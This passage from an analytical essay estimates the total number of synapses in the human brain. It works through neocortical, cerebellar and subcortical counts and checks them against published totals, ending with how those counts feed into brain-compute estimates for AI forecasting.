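The volume is corrected for compression by the knife, which had shortened the sections by 28% in the direction of the cut. Without that correction, the published estimate would correspond to about 0.20 synapses per cubic micrometre. If the tissue also shrank in alcohol and resin, the density would have to be corrected further downwards.

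White matter would have to fill about 40% of the slab to bring 0.17 up to Tang's 0.28. It would have to fill well over half to reach the 0.49 from autopsies of the same area, even after an allowance for neuropil. Some of the gap therefore remains unexplained. The patient's long epilepsy or its treatment may have contributed, although a pathologist who examined the tissue under a light microscope judged it normal.

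H01 is also sparse in neurons. It contains 16,087, so the estimate of 153 million synapses is about 9,500 per neuron, more than Tang's 6,940. Shapson-Coe and colleagues put the density at about 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a third below earlier estimates for human temporal cortex. *Of mice and men*, a comparison of human and mouse neurons, gives 25,700. The average in the brains Tang studied was about 40,000.

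At 16,000 per cubic millimetre, a neocortex of 590 cubic centimetres would have only 9.4 billion neurons, less than half the usual 20 billion. Scaling H01 by volume therefore carries its shortage of neurons over to the whole neocortex. Scaling by neurons gives

9,500 synapses per neuron × 20 billion neurons = 1.9 × 10¹⁴

This is close to Tang's total and about twice the total obtained by scaling up the same sample by volume. The ratio of synapses to neurons is probably the better basis for an estimate, because white matter adds volume to the sample but few synapses or neurons. It would give too high a total if the disease had removed neurons but left most of the synapses.

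### Synapses and connected pairs

Synapses outnumber the pairs of neurons they connect. In H01, 96.5% of the connections the software identified had one synapse, 3% had two, and fewer than 0.5% had three or more. That is an average of about 1.04 synapses per connection. The true average must be higher, because the software often broke an axon into fragments and treated each as a separate source.

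Shapson-Coe and colleagues repaired the fragments of one pyramidal neuron's axon by hand. Of the neuron's 397 partners, 72% received one synapse, 16% two, 7% three and 2% four. A few received many more, including one neighbour with 53, so the average was at least 1.5 synapses per partner. They had picked this neuron for its unusually strong connection to that neighbour, so the average for a typical neuron may be lower.

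*Neocortical circuits* (DeFelipe, Elston and colleagues, 2002) includes an older estimate by the anatomist Alan Peters, in which the number of synapses per connected pair of neurons is higher still. Peters supposed that a pyramidal neuron receives 5,000 synapses. About 1,000 neurons would supply the 4,250 excitatory synapses, roughly four each, and about 75 neurons would supply the 750 inhibitory ones. At that rate, a neocortex with 165 trillion synapses would have about 35 trillion connected pairs.

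### Which measurements can stand for the whole neocortex

A measurement can represent the whole neocortex only if every part had a known chance of being sampled. Among these studies, only *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* meets that condition. The ion-beam studies used a better way of recognising synapses, since an observer can follow each one through many images, but they covered only selected areas and layers. The entorhinal result can reasonably be scaled to the entorhinal cortex, and the others to layer III of the areas studied. Huttenlocher's absolute figure is unreliable even for the middle frontal gyrus.

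A few human studies give no figure that can be scaled up to the whole neocortex. *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex* (2022) reconstructs samples of mouse, macaque and human cortex in three dimensions, but it examines how their circuits differ. It found, for example, that the share of interneurons, the mostly inhibitory cells that connect locally, is 2.5 times as high in the human samples as in the mouse samples.

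*Ultrastructural heterogeneity of layer 4 excitatory synaptic boutons* reports 2.37 million synapses per cubic millimetre in human temporal cortex, or 0.0024 per cubic micrometre. This is over a hundred times lower than the ion-beam counts. At 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, it would mean about 90 synapses per neuron, whereas single neurons in H01 have thousands, so an error of scale seems likely. The study also reports four times as many synapses per unit volume in three women as in three men, and it appears to be the source that *The Sexual Dimorphic Synapse* cites for higher numbers in women. This sex difference deserves little weight because the counts behind it are so implausible.

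Excluding the samples with deposits, the ion-beam figures range from 0.39 to 0.77 synapses per cubic micrometre of neuropil, or about 0.35 to 0.69 per cubic micrometre of whole tissue. If the average density across the neocortex were in that range, the neocortex would have 2.1 to 4.1 × 10¹⁴ synapses. All of these figures are higher than Tang's, which suggests that Tang's observers may have overlooked faint synapses or overcorrected for shrinkage. The preference for layer III in the ion-beam sampling could also explain the difference. Only ion-beam samples from random positions across the neocortex would show which explanation is right.

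## Adding the rest of the brain and judging published totals

The count of 165 trillion synapses covers only the neocortex and leaves out the cerebellum, the hippocampus and everything beneath the cortex. Nobody has sampled those parts of the human brain in the same way, so estimates for them rely on cell counts, measurements of dendrites and data from rodents. These regions together probably add between 10% and 40% to the neocortical total.

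### Inputs to granule cells and Purkinje cells

Granule cells add very little to the total, despite their number. Their excitatory inputs, estimated earlier at roughly 3 × 10¹¹, are equal to only 0.2% of the neocortical total. In the review *The spiny relationship between parallel fibers, climbing fibers, and Purkinje cells*, Masoli, Rizza and colleagues (2025) cite reconstructions of human granule cells with only three dendrites. At one input per dendrite, the estimate would fall to about 2 × 10¹¹.

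Purkinje cells matter far more, but their number is uncertain by a factor of two. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* gives about 15 million, and *On the number of Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum* (1989) reports an average of 14.8 million in four women aged 71 to 93. Most later counts are higher. *Purkinje cell number and size, comparison of human and rat cerebella* (Andersen and Korbo, 1993) reports 30.5 million in five people, and Walløe and colleagues report 28 million in 19 men.

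Fichtl, Büttner and colleagues (2018), in *Delineation of Subregions in the Early Postnatal Human Cerebellum*, halved published adult totals of 22 to 31 million to compare them with counts from one side of the cerebellum. The halved counts they list, 11 to 15 million, could be mistaken for support for the lower figure.

The number of synapses on each cell comes from its spines:

spines per cell = total length of dendrites × spines per micrometre

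Masoli and colleagues list published human averages ranging from 9,500 to 63,600 micrometres for dendritic length and from about 0.9 to 6.8 spines per micrometre for spine density. Busch and Hansel (2025) traced five human Purkinje cells under a light microscope and reported the highest value for each in *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*. Multiplying their averages gives about 433,000 spines per cell. Masoli and colleagues give a maximum of about 470,000, which is closer to the 465,000 expected for a dendritic tree one standard deviation longer than average. They estimate about 360,000 for a typical cell, which matches 60,000 micrometres of dendrite at 6 spines per micrometre.

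Other measurements would give a much smaller number. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells in dendritic complexity* uses a density of 2 spines per micrometre. At that density, a cell with a total dendritic length of 20,000 micrometres, another value that Masoli and colleagues list, would have only 40,000 spines. The higher density is more credible because Busch and Hansel's mouse value of about 5 per micrometre agrees with recent electron microscopy. Light microscopes can easily miss small spines, and incomplete staining can hide whole branches.

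Masoli and colleagues assume that 93% of spines have a synapse, a figure from mice. At 360,000 spines per Purkinje cell, that makes about 335,000 synapses per cell. Fifteen to 30 million Purkinje cells would then receive a total of 0.5 to 1.0 × 10¹³ synapses.

### Whether a Purkinje cell could have a million synapses

Many authors have written that human Purkinje cells have a million spines or more. Masoli and colleagues trace this claim to a rat study that estimated 17.2 spines per micrometre and about 175,000 per cell, which others then scaled up to humans. They consider the rat figure six or seven times too high and cite Busch and Hansel as having disproved the claim of a million spines in humans.

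Busch and Hansel estimate 400,000 to 600,000 spines per cell but 500,000 to 1 million synaptic inputs, because one spine can carry several synapses. About 7% of the human spines had two heads, and roughly 10% were what they call spine clusters, large heads with typically four to six swellings. If each swelling holds a synapse, an average cell has about 750,000 synapses. Their microscope could not separate details closer than 242 nanometres, so they could not tell whether the swellings hold synapses. A cell could therefore have a million synapses, though it is unlikely to have a million spines.

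Double-headed spines also affect the lower estimate. In the mouse data that Masoli and colleagues use, 7% of spines have no synapse, but 15% have two heads that each receive an input. That makes 1.08 synapses per spine, so the correction should increase the spine count slightly instead of reducing it to 93%.

### Checking the cerebellum by volume and by outputs

In rodents, counting synapses by volume gives much higher numbers than counting spines. *Differential synapse density between Purkinje cell dendritic spine and parallel fiber varicosity* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2020) reports disector counts from the molecular layer in three parts of the rat cerebellum. This outer layer of the cerebellar cortex, where Purkinje dendrites meet granule cell axons, held 1.10 to 1.24 synapses per cubic micrometre. Dividing this density by the number of Purkinje cells per unit volume gave 192,000 to 305,000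 synapses per Purkinje cell, compared with about 35,000 spines per cell in mice.

The rat figures are probably too high. Andersen and Korbo found 0.61 million Purkinje cells in the rat, so Kim and colleagues' averages would mean 120 to 190 billion synapses in total, compared with the 28 billion and 60 billion given earlier. The error may come from dividing synapse density by cell density, which works only if both densities refer to the same tissue. The synapse images came from the middle of the molecular layer, but the cell bodies of Purkinje cells lie along its lower edge. If the frames for counting cells included tissue outside the layer, the number of synapses per cell would come out too high.

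Applying the rat density to humans requires the volume of the human molecular layer. *Three-Dimensional Digital Reconstruction of the Cerebellar Cortex* gives an area of 1,945 square centimetres and an average thickness of 0.32 millimetres, or about 62 cubic centimetres. *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* reports only 12.9 cubic centimetres per side, but its cerebellar hemispheres were also small, at 31 cubic centimetres each. *Granule cell and Purkinje cell number in human cerebella* gives 138 cubic centimetres for the whole cerebellum in young men and 114 in old men. The molecular layer made up 41% of the smaller hemispheres, and the same share of these larger cerebella would be 47 to 57 cubic centimetres, not far from 62.

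At 1.2 synapses per cubic micrometre, 62 cubic centimetres would hold 7.5 × 10¹³ synapses, or 2.7 million for each of 28 million Purkinje cells. This is nearly three times Busch and Hansel's upper limit. In the neocortex, rodents have several times as many synapses per unit volume as humans, so a rat density is likely to be too high for the human cerebellum too.

Counting outputs gives a more plausible result. *Mechanisms of human cerebellar dysmetria* states that each granule cell's axon contacts at least 300 Purkinje cells. With one synapse per contact, 69 billion granule cells would make 2.1 × 10¹³ synapses, or about 740,000 per Purkinje cell. This almost exactly matches Busch and Hansel's middle estimate, but that may be luck. The figure of 300 is not specifically human, and using Walløe and colleagues' 109 billion granule cells would raise the result to 3.3 × 10¹³.

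A reasonable range for the inputs to Purkinje cells is thus 0.5 to 3 × 10¹³. This range omits the synapses that granule cells make on inhibitory interneurons in the cerebellar cortex, and the inhibitory synapses that Purkinje cells receive. No human count covers either group. The synapses that Purkinje cells make on other neurons add a negligible 1.4 × 10¹⁰, at about 500 terminals per cell.

### Hippocampus, thalamus, brainstem and other regions

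The broadest survey of the remaining regions comes from mice. Santuy, Tomás-Roca and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the number of synapses in the hippocampus and brain-wide*, used animals with fluorescent versions of two proteins, PSD95 and SAP102, which occur at excitatory synapses. Under a light microscope the proteins appear as glowing spots. Many synapses contain both proteins, so the researchers added the two densities and corrected for the overlap:

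total spots = (PSD95 spots + SAP102 spots) ÷ (1 + c)

Here c is the fraction of all spots that contain both. In one area of the hippocampus, they found about 131 spots per 100 square micrometres. They then counted synapses in the same area with an ion-beam electron microscope and found 2.13 excitatory synapses per cubic micrometre. Dividing 2.13 by 131 gave a conversion factor of about 0.016, which they applied to existing spot counts from 113 regions.

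The estimates were 1.4 to 1.9 synapses per cubic micrometre in the part of the neocortex that handles touch, and 0.5 to 0.6 in the cerebellar cortex. The hypothalamus, the brainstem and the pallidum (a group of nuclei deep in the hemispheres) had the lowest values. In the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, the conversion gives 0.3 to 1.8, depending on the nucleus.

Santuy and colleagues call these numbers minimums because inhibitory synapses and some excitatory ones lack both proteins. That label depends on the hippocampal conversion factor holding elsewhere. Ion-beam counts in the touch area of young rats gave only 0.87 to 0.89, well below the supposed minimum for adult mice. Species and age may explain the difference, but the factor could also be too high for the neocortex.

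The ratios between regions are more useful for a human estimate than the densities themselves. In mice, the cerebellar cortex has about a third as many synapses per unit volume as the neocortex. Applying a third of the human neocortical density of 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre to roughly 90 to 110 cubic centimetres of cerebellar cortex gives about 10¹³ synapses, which is within the range estimated from Purkinje cells.

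### Scaling up from the neocortex

AI Impacts scaled up from an estimate for the neocortex. It reasoned that the neocortex makes up 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy, so the whole brain should have between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex. Starting from 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, this gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

The 80% comes from a neocortex of 1,006.5 cubic centimetres in a brain of 1,251.8. That neocortical volume is about twice the 514 cubic centimetres given earlier for men, so it almost certainly includes the white matter beneath the cortex. Without the white matter, the share for men would be about 41% and the multiplier 2.4. But that multiplier would be no better a guide, because much of the remaining volume would be white matter. The share of energy is an indirect measure too, because neurons also use energy to carry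 impulses along axons and to maintain themselves.

The same volumes help limit how many synapses the other regions can hold. Subtracting 1,006.5 from 1,251.8 leaves 245 cubic centimetres outside the neocortex and its white matter. The cerebellum takes up 114 to 138 of these, leaving roughly 110 to 130 for the hippocampus, the thalamus, the brainstem and everything else. At the neocortical density of 0.28 synapses per cubic micrometre, this remaining tissue would have 3 to 4 × 10¹³ synapses. At a third of that density, it would have about 1 × 10¹³. Judging by the mouse data, most of this tissue probably has a lower synapse density than the neocortex, although the human hippocampus has a higher one.

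| Part of the brain | Synapses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | 16.5 × 10¹³ | Random sampling of five men |
| Inputs to Purkinje cells | 0.5–3 × 10¹³ | Cell counts and synapses per cell |
| Inputs to granule cells | 0.02–0.04 × 10¹³ | Cell counts and inputs per cell |
| Other regions | 1–4 × 10¹³ | Leftover volume and assumed densities |
| Whole brain | 18–24 × 10¹³ | Sum |

The whole brain would therefore have about 1.8 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, or an average of 2,100 to 2,700 for each of its 86 billion neurons. Even if synapses were as dense in the human molecular layer as in the rat's, which is improbable, the total would rise only to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

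The neocortex is the larger source of uncertainty. If the ion-beam studies are right about its density, it has 2.1 to 4.1 × 10¹⁴ synapses. Applying the same densities to the other regions would give the whole brain 2.3 to 5.3 × 10¹⁴. AI Impacts' range overlaps both results, although its volume argument does not support that range.

### Totals in circulation

Several widely quoted totals fall outside these ranges or cover only part of the brain. AI Impacts quotes two textbook figures for the cerebral cortex, from Shepherd's *The Synaptic Organization of the Brain* (1998) and Koch's *Biophysics of Computation* (1999), and two claims that appeared on Wikipedia in 2015. BioNumbers lists another cortical figure, from Roth and Dicke's *Evolution of the brain and intelligence* (2005).

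| Figure | What it covers | How obtained | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 × 10¹⁴ (Shepherd) | Cerebral cortex | Equals 6,000 synapses for each of 10 billion neurons | Neuron count about half the usual figure |
| 2.4 × 10¹⁴ (Koch) | Cerebral cortex | Equals 12,000 for each of 20 billion neurons | Average well above the 6,940 from sampling |
| 3.6 × 10¹⁴ (Roth and Dicke) | Cerebral cortex | 29,800 synapses per neuron | Average missing from the cited source |
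| 7 × 10¹⁴ (Wikipedia, 2015) | Whole brain | 7,000 × 100 billion neurons | Neocortical average applied to every neuron |
| 10¹⁵ (Wikipedia, 2015) | Whole brain at age three | No calculation given | Far above the measured childhood peak |

Koch's total is four times Shepherd's because Koch's estimate uses twice as many neurons and twice as many synapses on each. With 20 billion neurons, Shepherd's average number of synapses per neuron would give a total of 1.2 × 10¹⁴.

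Roth and Dicke's total implies about 12 billion cortical neurons. BioNumbers did not find their average of 29,800 synapses per neuron in the paper they cite. A more likely source is DeFelipe, whom Nowinski's *From the synaptome to the connectome* (2025) credits with an average of 29,642 synapses per cortical neuron. DeFelipe's values range from about 16,000 in layer IV to 100,000 in layer I. Layer I has few cell bodies, and most of its synapses are on dendrites that rise from deeper layers, so its value does not mean that each of its neurons has 100,000 inputs.

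The misused figure of 7,000 connections per neuron comes from Drachman's *Do we have brain to spare?* (2005), as quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*. Drachman's paper correctly applies this average only to the roughly 20 billion neurons in the neocortex. Wikipedia cited Drachman but applied the average to 100 billion neurons, an error that AI Impacts spotted.

In the next sentence, Drachman puts 0.15 quadrillion synapses in the cortex, "or about a trillion synapses per cubic centimeter". Both numbers can be right only if the cortex has a volume of 150 cubic centimetres, about a third of the average given earlier for women. A trillion per cubic centimetre equals one per cubic micrometre, which is close to Huttenlocher's doubtful figure from 1979. Multiplying Drachman's density by a realistic volume gives about 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses instead of 1.5 × 10¹⁴.

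Huttenlocher's work may also explain the claim that a three-year-old has a quadrillion synapses. Multiplying the infant peak of 1.66 synapses per cubic micrometre by an adult neocortex volume of 590 cubic centimetres gives 9.8 × 10¹⁴, though it is unknown whether anyone made this calculation. The peak was only about 50% above the adult level, so an adult whole-brain total of 1.8 to 2.4 × 10¹⁴ would suggest at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ in early childhood.

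BioNumbers also lists two figures from Sporns and colleagues (2005), 10¹³ synapses in the cortex and 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. If both were right, 99% of synapses would be outside the cortex, which no measurement supports.

### How the range enters other estimates

Nowinski's paper estimates the computer storage needed for a map of every neuron and synapse. It uses averages of 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 synapses per neuron, and its simplest model needs between 8.5 and 297 petabytes (a petabyte is 10¹⁵ bytes). Nearly all of this 35-fold range comes from the choice of average. One worked example miscalculates half of 100 billion × 1,000 as 500 billion synapses, then treats that as 0.5 × 10¹⁵. The correct figure is 0.05 × 10¹⁵, which would cut the example's storage from 9.9 to 2.7 petabytes.

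AI forecasters face the same problem when they estimate how much computation a machine would need to match a brain. One common approach multiplies the number of synapses by the signals each receives per second and the operations needed to imitate each signal. At one signal per second and one operation per signal, 10¹⁴ synapses would require 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 10¹⁵ would require ten times as many. Forecasters who use the full published range therefore have a tenfold uncertainty in their result, in addition to the uncertainty about signals and operations. AI Impacts, which compiled its estimate for its work on AI timelines, narrows the synapse count to a range of less than twofold.
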